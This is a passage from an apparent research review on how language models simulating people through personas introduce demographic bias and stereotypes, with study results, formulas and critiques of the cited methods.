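| White | Midwest, hiking, honesty | 1.684 | 1.917 |

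The distinctive words of the real Hispanic participants included "technical", "science" and "freedom", and those of the real Asian participants included "anime" and "patient". People in all groups wrote mostly about work, family and what they liked.

The diversity scores show that the personas in some racial groups are already less varied when the models write them. Within each race, real people differed from one another by similar amounts, but the models wrote fairly varied white personas and much more uniform Asian and American Indian ones. Only comparisons between these scores are safe. Under the paper's formula, an average distance of this kind can't rise much above 1, so the published figures, which are higher, must be on some other scale.

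The texts were also more flattering than the participants' own. On one measure of sentiment, which runs from −1 to 1, the Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and the Hispanic participants 0.48. The paper calls this "benevolent bias". The praise makes the stereotype harder to notice, because a reader checking for insults would find nothing wrong with resilient, vibrant people who are proud of their heritage.

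The comparison is somewhat unfair to the prompts that stated only race, because a model told only that a person is Black has little else to build on, while a real participant has a whole life to describe. The full profiles are a better test. They increased the overall diversity of the model-written texts from 1.621 to 1.713, still well below the human 1.910, and racially marked words remained common. The extra facts therefore reduced the emphasis on race but did not eliminate it.

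The study shows that a racial label changes what a model writes, but none of these personas had to vote, buy anything or decide whether to evacuate, so it doesn't show whether words like "abuela" or "resilience" then change a decision. The protest scenario suggests that an explicit statement about attitudes does, but a detail like a grandmother's cooking may not.

### Personas that begin without labels

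The generator can also work in reverse, inferring labels from a person's character. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe the respondent, including gender, race, religion and politics. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no items, such as "Are you a worrier?", and none is about these attributes.

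All five models received the same 826 sets of answers. These are the averages over ten runs:

| Generator model | Women | White | Conservative | Centrist | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 75.1% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 99.0% | 0.1% | 64.5% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 62.0% | 0.6% | 90.7% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 32.6% | 1.9% | 65.4% |
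| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 99.1% | 42.9% | 10.4% | 37.2% |

The same answers can't imply both that nine in ten of these people are women and that none are, so most of the demographic make-up must have come from the generators' own defaults. The invented people were also young, with an average age of 28 to 32, and mostly lived in large American cities and worked in fields that require a good education.

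Amidei and colleagues describe the politics of these populations as centrist or progressive. That holds for the GPT models and Claude, which produced almost no conservatives, but not for Llama 3.1 70B, which produced more conservatives than progressives. Only one of the five models produced a progressive majority. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may have different defaults.

GPT-4o wrote the questionnaire answers while playing a group modelled on Spanish university students, 79% of whom were women, with an average age of about 19. The experiment therefore can't show how the generators would handle answers from real people, who contradict themselves more. It does show how errors can accumulate when one model's output becomes another's input, since the generators turned the Spanish students into Americans about ten years older.

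In a further test, Amidei and colleagues changed the answers so that every person scored as high as possible on psychoticism, the questionnaire's name for a tendency towards aggression and disregard for rules. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Llama 3.1 70B, the share of atheists rose from 2% to 80%. The rise in atheists has an obvious source, because one psychoticism item asks whether marriage is old-fashioned and should be done away with, and a "yes" suggests a less religious person, but none of the items suggests a non-binary person. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking psychoticism to gender identity, and they warn that the models may be treating a minority as disordered.

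When the personas retook the questionnaire, they mostly reproduced the scores they had started from. GPT-4o's personas averaged 0.87 out of 6 for psychoticism, compared with 0.85 in the original answers. A researcher who checked only whether the personalities matched would have found little wrong, even if the population was 99% white.

The retest also provides evidence that the text of the descriptions influences the answers. The descriptions often repeated the questionnaire almost word for word. For example, one persona "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", which closely follows an item about keeping in the background. A simulator given such a sentence only has to copy the answer to the matching item.

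### Whether the stories make simulations less accurate

If generated stories were the main source of error, simulations without them should match people better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*. They compared the models' answers with the results of 15 published studies of how people think and act when faced with privacy or online security risks.

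Every simulated participant was labelled by sex, age, education and income. Some had only these labels. Others also had a story with a name, hobbies and life experiences, which the generator had to write without mentioning security or privacy. In two further versions, the story described either the person's general attitude to privacy or beliefs relevant to the particular test. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and the four versions averaged between 58.7 and 59.5, so adding a story made almost no difference overall.

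The averages combine effects in opposite directions. On surveys of attitudes, the labels alone scored about 66, the general story 70.9 and the story about general attitudes to privacy 71.9, but the story written for the test scored only 54.5. When asked whether they shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away, 754 of 759 personas with the story written for the test gave the highest possible answer. With the privacy story, 461 did so and the rest were spread over three lower answers. Of the personas with the privacy story, 125 mentioned a practical obstacle, such as not owning a shredder, while only one with the story written for the test mentioned lacking the equipment.

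This is the same fault as in the protest scenario. When the generator is given the question, it tends to write the answer into the persona, which makes the population unrealistically uniform. The effect depends on the model. Stories written for the test lowered GPT-5's attitude score from 67.6 to 40.4 (at minimal reasoning) but raised GPT-4.1 Nano's from 78.6 to 81.9.

On tests of behaviour the order reversed. Stories written for the test scored highest, at 58.6, followed by labels alone at 56.7, with the general stories slightly below the labels. One test measured whether a visible link to a privacy policy made people more willing to give a website their real details. Personas with a general attitude to privacy gave fake details almost every time, with or without the link. Personas with a story written for the test all gave fake details without the link, but only 21 of 100 did with it. People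 in the original study had also disclosed more when they saw the link.

The scoring rule for behaviour may have favoured those stories, however. Let r be the rate of the behaviour in one condition divided by its rate in the other, arranged so that a value above 1 matches the direction found in people. For r between 1 and 100, the score is

50 + 50 · ln(r) / ln(100).

This formula leaves out the size of the human effect. If people disclose 1.4 times as often in one condition, a simulation that reproduces this exactly scores 54, while one that exaggerates it to 10 times scores 75. Because exaggeration can raise the score, a higher score on the behaviour tests does not necessarily mean a more accurate simulation. Li, Li and colleagues also measured mainly whole populations. Only four of the 30 tests compared demographic groups, so their results are better evidence about accuracy than about bias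 between groups.

Two other comparisons disagree about whether more detailed personas make simulations more accurate. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) simulated people's preferences between designs and found that personas given the original participants' demographics and personalities did no better than personas with no features. The detailed personas' answers differed from the human ones in 46% of tasks, practically the same share as in the baseline (p = 0.87). *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) found that longer and more realistic profiles brought personality test scores closer to human norms, and it attributes most reported problems with such simulations, including bias, to a lack of detail.

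A personality test can't fully support that last claim, because the personas in *The Personality Trap* also had the intended personalities and were still almost all white in four of the five models. The claim also doesn't fit the election results, where extra detail made the forecasts worse. But a model generated that detail, and details taken from real people may have a different effect.

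## The view that the model fills in what the prompt leaves out

A simulation can be badly skewed even without background stories. GPT-4.1 gave Kamala Harris nearly every vote in California when it was prompted with only census labels. One explanation is that the simulator model fills in the missing facts. A prompt may describe only a 45-year-old woman from Ohio, but the model has to answer as somebody with a job, an income and a party, and it may assume different ones for a man. On this view, assumptions that appear in neither the prompt nor the output can create a gap between groups.

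Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, first posted in 2023, trace the problem to a difference between real and simulated participants. In an experiment on prices, the price a researcher shows a real shopper can't change what she paid last month. But the model creates a simulated shopper from the prompt, so everything the prompt omits can depend on what it includes. If the researcher raises the price, the model may produce a shopper with a different past in a different shop, and the researcher is then comparing two shoppers as well as two prices. Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that something else that affects the outcome changes along with the factor under study.

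### The pricing experiment

Gui and Toubia chose a top-selling product from each of 40 grocery categories and varied its price from zero to double the regular Walmart price in steps of 20%, which gave 11 prices per product. They used GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, as the simulator.

They first checked whether changing the product's price also changed facts that it should not affect. The prompt described a shopper looking at the product at a given price and left a blank for one other fact, such as what the shopper had paid last time. When the current price was higher, the model filled in a higher past price, a higher price for a rival brand, and more days until the product expired. Changing a price tag in an experiment would not change any of these facts. The patterns are plausible in real shops, though, because an expensive shop charges more for everything and most shops mark down food that is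 about to expire.

Gui and Toubia then had the model decide whether to buy, 50 times for each product at each price. To compare its answers with people's, they recruited 1,000 Americans, excluded nine under rules set in advance, and asked the rest about all 40 products at random prices. People bought less as the price rose, while GPT-4o mini's purchases rose at first and then fell, even without the price of zero.

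The filled-in facts could explain the curve. A shopper who takes a low price to mean that the milk expires tomorrow may not buy it, and one who assumes she paid double last time may pay that much again. However, the model filled in the facts and made the purchase decisions in separate prompts, so the experiment shows that both patterns exist but not that one caused the other. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because the model saw one price at a time, while each person saw 40 products, some free and some at twice the usual price, and could easily have guessed that the researchers had made the prices up.

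### One prompt, two questions

Gui and Toubia argue that the problem is in the prompt. They define a prompting strategy as a rule s that assigns a prompt s(q) to each question q. The strategy is ambiguous if it assigns the same prompt, s(q₁) = s(q₂), to two questions whose correct answers, a₁ and a₂, differ.

The purchase prompt is ambiguous in this sense. Let D be the price and Y the decision to buy. The researcher wants to know

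P(Y | do(D = d)),

the probability of a purchase when somebody sets the price to d. The "do" marks an intervention. But the same prompt also fits

P(Y | D = d),

the probability of a purchase among shoppers who happen to come across the price d. The two differ when the price is related to other things that affect the purchase, as it usually is in sales records. Models learn mostly from a world in which nobody randomised the prices, so Gui and Toubia think it plausible that a model will answer the second question.

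They prove that a better model can't fix this. When q₁ and q₂ produce the same prompt, a model f gives both the same answer, so f(s(q₁)) = f(s(q₂)). If that answer is right for q₁, it is wrong for q₂. More training or intelligence doesn't help, because the prompt doesn't contain the information that separates the two questions.

The proof correctly shows that no model can answer both questions correctly from one prompt. But a developer could train a model to treat every such prompt as an experiment. That model would give experimenters the right answer and fail only the people who wanted the other answer. The proof therefore can't show how large the error will be in a given model, or even that it will affect experimenters.

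### From prices to labels

Gui and Toubia tested prices, so applying their argument to demographic labels is an inference. Changing "man" to "woman" changes one word of the prompt, but the model may also change the job, income and household that it assumes. Let h be an unstated fact of this kind. The probability that a simulated woman chooses an action is

P(Y | woman) = Σ P(Y | woman, h) · P(h | woman),

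where the sum runs over the possible values of h. A gap between women and men can arise because the model treats a woman and a man with the same h differently. It can also arise because the model assumes a different h for each.

Politics makes a good example, because Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, measured what four models from 2024 assume about it. They asked for profiles of people and gave only a sex, a race or an age group, either stated outright or implied by a name. When the prompt stated the sex, Command R+ made 70% of the men conservative and 18% of the women. Suppose that simulated conservatives choose an expensive green car 30% of the time and everyone else chooses it 70% of the time, whatever their sex. Then

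men: 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42
women: 0.18 × 0.30 + 0.82 × 0.70 = 0.63.

The demographic parity difference is 0.21, although sex had no direct effect on anyone's choice. If the prompt had stated the same politics for everyone, the gap would have been zero. The car percentages are invented, and a model that writes "conservative" when asked for a profile may not use that trait when asked about a car. But the example shows how a label can produce a gap without any association between the label and the action.

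Another model would produce a different gap. GPT-4o mini made all the men and women liberal, so assumed politics could not cause a gap between them. Assumed religion could, because the model made 53.6% of the people with male names Christian and 86.4% of those with female names. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 95.2% of the people with male names engineers. When a prompt states the job but omits the sex, models fill in the sex instead. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) describes an audit of 41 occupations in which four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, usually gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender.

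People also fill in gaps when they read about somebody or something unfamiliar. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) told 3,080 Americans about a country that was building a nuclear bomb and varied whether it was a democracy. In the plainest version, readers who were told it was a democracy also thought it was richer, more Christian and more likely to be an American ally. The two groups' beliefs differed on all ten background facts in the survey. Gui and Toubia's contrast between people and models therefore holds for people who answer about their own lives, but a model playing a stranger is more like a reader imagining one.

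Filling in a fact is sometimes appropriate. Today's price can't change last month's price, but real women and men differ on average in jobs and incomes. A survey researcher who wants to know how women answer needs those differences included, while a researcher testing whether a model treats a woman differently from an otherwise identical man needs them excluded. The prompt "You are a 45-year-old woman from Ohio" fits both purposes, so it is ambiguous in Gui and Toubia's sense. The assumed facts become a problem for the survey researcher when they don't match the population, for example when the model assumes every man and woman is a liberal.

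The assumed facts also have to matter for the answer. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports a rerun of an earlier test in which models gave advice on medical cases. After the researchers removed questions about conditions specific to one sex, swapping or deleting the gender words had no more effect than paraphrasing the text in both models tested. Any assumptions the models made about the patients' jobs or households apparently had little effect on their advice.

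### The same problem in newer models

GPT-4o mini is an old model, but newer ones also change the person along with the treatment. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, tested six, including Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B. They gave each simulated user an age and a sex, then showed it one of two statements, each favouring a different answer to a political survey question. Afterwards they asked about facts that the statement should not have changed, such as the user's race, citizenship and party. To measure how far the answers differed between the two conditions, they used the total variation distance,

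TV = ½ Σ |P₁(z) − P₀(z)|,

where P₁(z) and P₀(z) are the shares of users giving answer z in each condition. TV is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two groups have no answer in common.

The simulated users' backgrounds differed substantially between the conditions, an effect Lin and colleagues call user drift. In two further experiments, simulated users talked to an assistant that either praised or criticised a book or a film. Most models showed user drift in these experiments too, although by very different amounts.

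In the film experiment, GPT-OSS 20B and the small Gemma 3 4B hardly drifted. Lin and colleagues point out that they expected these models to be the worst at inferring a person from context. If that is the reason, models that are better at this will drift more. But Gemma 3 4B drifted more than any other model in the political survey, so the evidence that drift increases with ability is weak.

Some of the measured drift may be realistic or due to chance. A persuasive statement could change which party a real person claims to support, though not the person's race. Chance also pushes TV above zero in small samples, and the Gemini 3 Flash results came from only ten personas with five trials each.

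Personality traits have similar side effects. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a persona's appetite for risk and asked it to choose between products in vivid and muted colours, such as a tangerine phone case and a pewter one. In all 13 models they tested, changing only the risk appetite changed such choices. The prompt did not specify the persona's taste in colour, so the models broke no instruction.

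### Stating the missing facts

Stating more facts in the prompt leaves the model fewer to assume. When Gui and Toubia gave their simulated shoppers an age, an income, a household and other demographic details, the demand curve improved but still did not match the human one.

They then built personas from data on a panel of real people who had answered the same pricing questions and many others. They added facts to the personas in 12 stages. The error in the table is the average difference between the simulated and real probabilities of buying a product at a given price, so 0.10 means the simulation was off by 10 percentage points on average.

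| Facts in the prompt | What the latest stage added | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Demographics, income, religion and politics | 0.225 |
| 15 | A score from tightwad to spendthrift | 0.097 |
| 17 | Two measures of impatience | 0.099 |
| 18 | Risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 21 | Numeracy | 0.171 |
| 25 | Environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
| 30 | Five personality traits | 0.193 |

One fact about spending habits cut the error by more than half. Most of that improvement disappeared as more facts were added to the prompt, although the error was still smaller with 30 facts than with 14. Gui and Toubia suggest that a fact in the prompt gets more weight than it would have in a real decision. People buying crisps rarely think about their environmental attitudes, but a model given a score for those attitudes may use it. The table doesn't prove this. Gui and Toubia added the facts in only one order, so the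 later facts may have been less useful, or the model may have processed a longer list of scores poorly.

A test with Coca-Cola gives a clearer example of undue weight. To stop the model from guessing the price of a rival brand, Gui and Toubia stated it as $8.26, Coca-Cola's own regular price. The 500 simulated shoppers then bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused it if it cost more. Real shoppers differ in how much they like Coca-Cola, and many never check the rival's price.

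Suchecki and Florès measured this weight directly, using personas that contained 31 facts about real Europeans. For each question, they divided the variation that the persona could explain among the 31 facts. On whether the government should reduce income differences, how much a person valued equal treatment accounted for 14.1% of the explained variation in people's answers, 47.6% in Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 67.0% in GPT-5-mini's. Country was the best predictor for people, at 35.6%. On feeling responsible for climate change, how much a person cared about nature accounted for 24.9% of the explained variation in people's answers and 62.4% in GPT-5-mini's.

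Both models relied heavily on whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question, whereas people's answers often depended more on where they lived. The prompt's layout may explain part of this, since Suchecki and Florès kept the facts in a fixed order, with personal values last, just before the question. Removing the dominant fact didn't make the models weigh the remaining facts as people do. In GPT-5-mini, the second most influential fact became dominant for 13 of the 15 questions.

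The same study included a question about interest in politics, although the personas didn't mention it or anything closely related. GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" 88.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 79.7%, compared with 33.2% of people. One in five people were not interested at all, compared with only about one in a thousand simulated people. Both models seem to have filled in nearly the same level of interest each time.

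Adding facts can even increase drift. In Lin and colleagues' political survey, several models drifted more after the prompt stated the user's region, income, education and marital status. Dafoe and colleagues explain that telling human readers a country is in the Middle East would make the word "democracy" a stronger clue to the country's religion, because democracy and religion are more closely related there than worldwide. Similarly, a persona's region or education could make a political statement a stronger clue to the persona's party.

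Facts closer to the topic usually reduced the drift. To obtain them, Lin and colleagues questioned the simulated users in both conditions, picked one of the answers at random and wrote it into both versions of the persona. As they added more facts, the estimated effect of the statement or conversation stabilized. They had no human results to compare it with, so a stable estimate could still be wrong. And because the facts came from the model, the procedure can make two simulated groups more like each other without making them more like real people.

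*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that simulated changes of opinion differed significantly from human ones unless the model received realistic starting opinions. Demographics and personality traits made no significant difference.

Stating that a person has no relevant preference is much less effective than stating a preference. Ren and colleagues tested this with 477 decision problems on five open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B, Qwen2.5 32B, Mistral 24B and OLMo 2 32B. They counted a problem as affected if changing one trait, such as risk appetite, moved an unrelated choice by more than 0.15 on the TV scale, which for two options means 15 percentage points. When the prompt stated a definite preference, at most 3.6% of the problems were affected in any model. When it stated that the person had no preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% were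 affected, depending on the model. The models could usually report the lack of preference correctly when asked, so a correct answer about the persona doesn't show that a model's choices will fit it. Adding detailed background stories did not solve the problem.

By intervening inside the models, the team traced most of the drift to the step where a model compares the options and refers back to the persona's described risk appetite. Blocking that step reduced the drift by 72% to 88% but also removed nearly all of the intended effect on risky choices. A stated preference worked because it pushed the choice so strongly towards one option that risk appetite could hardly change it. This suggests that a stated fact prevents drift by dominating the answer, the same undue weight Gui and Toubia warn about. A researcher who writes "liberal" into every persona may therefore stop the model from inferring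 politics from sex, but end up with personas that answer every question as liberals.

### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia prefer to remove the ambiguity by describing the experiment in the prompt. They told the model that a survey had drawn the price at random from a stated range and that the customer saw only one price. They tested this on OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, and the error fell in every model, by 1% to more than 60%.

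For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 without the description of the experiment to 0.397 with it. Both figures are poor. A rule that always predicted a 50% chance of purchase could never miss by more than 0.5, so the model did worse than that rule without the description. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, helped far more. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o mini on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The error was 0.134 when neither the training nor the test prompts described the experiment, and 0.113 when both did.

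The description was most useful when the training data were mixed. After Gui and Toubia added 10,000 records of Amazon purchases, which included no cases where someone decided against a product, the error without any description rose to 0.233. With the description in both training and testing, the error was 0.120. The description probably helped by marking which data came from an experiment, so that the Amazon records had less effect on what the model learned about prices.

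The test on untuned models has its own confound. The original prompt told the model that it was a customer, while the revised one told it that it was an expert in predicting customers. The revised prompt also gave the lowest and highest prices, and the regular price lies exactly halfway between them. The improvement could have come from the new role, the price range or the statement that the price was random. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in psychology, raises the further objection that describing the experiment may alter the psychological process that the researcher wants to simulate. A shopper who knows that the price is random, for example, may respond to it differently from an ordinary shopper.

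Labels pose a harder problem, because nobody can assign a person's sex or race at random. Dafoe and colleagues faced this problem with human readers. Their most successful method was to describe an event that made the key fact a matter of luck, such as an assassin's bullet that either killed a president and ended a democracy or only wounded him. For a study of welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya, they found it difficult to imagine such an event for race, so they could only add facts. A rating of the applicant's quality as a worker reduced the differences in readers' assumptions, but did not remove those about the applicants' childhood poverty and the chance that they would have another child.

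When the model judges somebody else, a researcher can put random names on identical applications and truthfully tell the model so, but a model given this information may simply ignore the name, and the test would then miss the bias it was meant to find. When the model plays the person, the prompt could instead explain how the researcher chose the people. It could state that the woman comes from a random sample of women in Ohio, if the researcher wants to know how women in Ohio answer, or that the study pairs each woman with a man who has the same job, income and household, if the researcher wants to know what difference sex makes among otherwise similar people. Either statement would remove the ambiguity, but Gui and Toubia's results cover only prices, so they don't show whether a model would answer the two versions differently.

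## The view that results depend on how an identity is signalled

A prompt can state that a person is a 45-year-old woman from Ohio. It can also suggest who she is by giving her first name, mentioning her church choir, repeating an earlier conversation she had with a chatbot, or asking the question in her dialect. According to the fourth explanation, these cues change a model's answers in different ways because each carries information besides who she is. The gap a study finds between two groups therefore depends partly on which cue the researchers chose.

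A first name suggests age and social class as well as sex and race, and these associations vary by place. *ImplicitBBQ* notes that Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French. A dialect suggests a region and a degree of formality, and it also changes the wording of the question. A past conversation reveals a person's interests, and a list of hobbies does so more directly still. A demographic label carries the least extra information, although it still leads models to assume other facts about the person. It is also the least natural cue when a model is answering a user. People seldom mention their race before asking about a rash, so a model may treat a stated race as a request for tailored advice.

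### Six cues for the same ten personas

Weeber and colleagues compared six cues on seven models from 2024 and early 2025: two each from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and GPT-4o mini. They used ten personas, each defined by a single attribute (three genders, four racial groups and three age groups). Two cues were a label and a first name in the user's message, and two more put the same label or name in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The other two were an earlier conversation between a real person and a chatbot, and a similar conversation written by a model.

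The 1,666 questions were requests for medical, legal or salary advice, for answers about government benefits or politics, or for a judgment on a medical claim or on who was in the wrong in a Reddit post. The last 166 were requests for help writing about political issues. With five versions of each cue and three answers to each prompt, the experiment produced about 10.5 million responses.

Average answers correlated strongly between cues, at 0.91 to 0.96, but much of this agreement probably comes from differences between the questions. A model will suggest a higher salary for a software engineer than for a museum educator whichever cue it receives. The correlation across all the questions can therefore be high even if the small differences between groups change with the cue. On medical claims alone, the correlations fell to between 0.73 and 0.90.

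The gaps between groups were much less stable. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of task and attribute. A label in the user's message produced a significant gap in 20 of them, a real conversation in nine, and a name in the system prompt in one. Only two of those nine showed exactly the same significant differences under any other cue.

The table gives some of the gaps, averaged over the models. Bold figures are significant at the 1% level, and "points" are percentage points.

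| Gap | Label from user | Label in system prompt | Real conversation | Model-written conversation | Name from user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested salary, aged 55+ minus 18–34 | **+$7,849** | **+$5,286** | −$177 | +$276 | +$58 |
| Advised to seek care, aged 55+ minus 18–34 | **+13.1 points** | **+10.5** | +0.3 | **−1.6** | +0.2 |
| Advised to seek care, Black minus white | **+8.9 points** | **+5.3** | **+1.3** | −0.3 | −0.1 |
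| Agreement with Reddit's verdict, Black minus white | **−4.0 points** | **−1.1** | **+1.2** | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Agreement with Reddit's verdict, non-binary minus male | **−7.1 points** | **−2.8** | **−1.7** | +0.1 | −0.5 |

A researcher who used labels would conclude that the models judge Reddit disputes less accurately for Black users than for white ones, while one who used real conversations would conclude the opposite. Names have a small effect in the last row because no first name reliably marks someone as non-binary, so the team had to use unisex names.

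The significance tests make the conversation results look more reliable than they are. Each racial or gender persona received more than 50,000 answers about the Reddit posts, so a gap of about one point could easily be statistically significant. But those answers came from only five conversations per persona, and the team did not control what the conversations were about. The gap between Black and white users may therefore reflect what a handful of people happened to discuss.

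### What a past conversation tells the model

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used about 34,500 real conversations instead of a handful. They added questions from the same advice benchmark to the end of each and collected answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. Where suggested salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Suggestions for two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

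The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. For one salary question, the advice depended on whether the person had been talking about a job search or travel. Because different groups tend to discuss different things, topics are partly a stand-in for groups and can still produce unequal advice.

The models may not have identified the groups at all. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave a larger model, Kimi K2.6, about 7,500 of the conversations and asked it to guess seven facts about each user. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

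### Dialect and the group a model recognises

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) added dialect to the comparison in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, asking for medical, legal and salary advice that should not depend on the user's race or gender. For the dialect cue, another model translated the questions into African American Vernacular English (for example, "I done had unexplained weight loss"), and a native speaker checked the translations.

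For each prompt, they subtracted the model's answer without a cue from its answer with one, then correlated the shifts produced by different cues. This is a better test than correlating raw answers because it removes the differences between questions. Shifts from different lists of typically Black names correlated at 0.99, although the lists shared few names. Names and labels correlated at about 0.84, but dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49.

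The kind of cue mattered more than the group it signalled. Shifts for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled both groups, while shifts for the same group correlated at about 0.66 when the kinds of cue differed. Part of this may come from the added text itself, because a line giving the user's name changes the prompt whether the name is Tyrone or Scott.

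These differences were large enough to reverse conclusions. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race did better. The same was true of gender. A study with a single cue would get a different direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because the majority may itself be wrong.

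To find out why the cues gave different results, Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. Llama and GPT-5.2 identified more than 99% of the users labelled as Black. When dialect was the cue, the rates were 14.5% for Llama and 9.7% for GPT-5.2. With names, GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names. With past conversations, the rate was below 2% for every model. A study that uses names or conversations may therefore find no racial gap because the model did not infer the user's race.

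A cue can also change an answer when the model doesn't identify the group. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than those of any other model, so the form of the language itself must have had an effect. One part of that form, the school grade needed to read the text, predicted answers in all nine combinations. With GPT-5.2, each extra grade was associated with a suggested salary $254 lower, and a guess that the user was Black was associated with one $1,239 higher. The race the researchers meant to signal had no significant effect once the analysis included these two factors.

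Dialect also affects how cautiously a model answers. Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that dialect reduced refusals to nearly zero in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B.

### Names and labels when the model plays the person

The experiments described so far test models that serve a user. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested models that play the person, as in a simulated survey. They combined each of three ways of assigning the role with each of three ways of signalling the person's demographic group.

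| | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the role | Direct | "You are a Hispanic woman" |
| | Third person | "Think of a Hispanic woman" |
| | Interview | An interviewer asks for the person's gender and race, and the person answers |
| Signalling the group | Surname and title | "Ms. Hernandez" |
| | Label | "a Hispanic woman" |
| | Named category | "a person of race Hispanic, and gender female" |

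Lutz and colleagues had five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families write self-descriptions and social media profiles as members of 15 groups. They counted the words that set each group apart from white or male personas and measured how varied the texts within each group were. They also had the models answer 100 Pew survey questions as members of eight of the groups, then calculated the Wasserstein distance between those answers and real Americans' answers.

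Surnames and the interview format both reduced the number of distinctive words in all five models. The largest difference was in language. When the prompt told OLMo 2 32B to think of a person with a Hispanic label, 98.8% of the self-descriptions were classed as not in English, although the whole prompt was in English. None were when the prompt used a surname instead of the label, or when it used the label in an interview. The stereotype therefore depended on the sentence around the word "Hispanic" as well as on the word itself.

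Reducing stereotypes did not always make opinions more accurate. Lutz and colleagues report that surnames and interviews can each bring a model's answers closer to people's, and they recommend the interview format. The results for OLMo 2 7B, the model closest to human opinion, support only the claim about interviews. Its average distance from human answers was 0.14 with a direct label and 0.12 with a label in an interview, but 0.14 with surnames in every format. Random answers would have scored 0.25, and two of the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, were further from human answers than that.

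A likely reason is that a surname conveys less about the group. A model that doesn't recognise Ms. Hernandez as Hispanic will neither write a stereotype of a Hispanic woman nor reproduce the real opinions of Hispanic women. It may also infer the wrong group. Some surnames common among Black Americans led the models to describe people living in France, including a history enthusiast from Paris called Mr. Jeanbaptiste. Uninformative or misread surnames may also explain why Schelb and colleagues found so little difference between personas identified only by title and surname.

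### Abstaining for named groups

Weeber and colleagues found the largest gaps with labels, but *ImplicitBBQ* found far more bias when the prompt avoided them. The benchmark adapts questions from BBQ, an older test that describes two people and asks which one did something or has some trait. In half the cases the description doesn't contain the answer, so the model should answer "unknown". One story describes an old man helping a younger one remember a party and asks who has trouble remembering things. *ImplicitBBQ* instead calls them Person A and Person B and adds that one has wrinkles and the other has smooth skin.

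The team took 140 possible cues from a database of common associations, asked students which group each one suggested, and kept the 64 that the students agreed on. No cue for race met that standard, so the benchmark covers age, gender, region, religion, caste and economic status.

Eight open models correctly answered "unknown" 88% of the time on average when the prompt named the groups, but 27% when it only implied them. Their average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.32, where 0 means no lean towards the stereotype and 1 means a stereotyped answer every time. When the prompt gave an irrelevant fact such as "Person A has a blue pen", every open model answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the new format did not cause the change.

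The score combines two things, and only one of them changed much. If a is the share of "unknown" answers and p is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype, then

bias = (1 − a)(2p − 1).

Putting the published averages into this formula gives a p of roughly 0.71 with named groups and 0.72 with implied ones. When the models picked a person, they leaned towards the stereotype about as strongly in both cases, but they picked a person far more often when the prompt didn't name a group.

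Three closed models did better but also lost accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 98% to 69%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 97% to 80%, and GPT-5 mini from 91% to 42%. For implied groups, GPT-5 mini's bias scores leaned towards the stereotype for region (0.36) and against it for religion (−0.19) and gender (−0.18). These cancelled out to an average of 0.00, which could be mistaken for random guessing.

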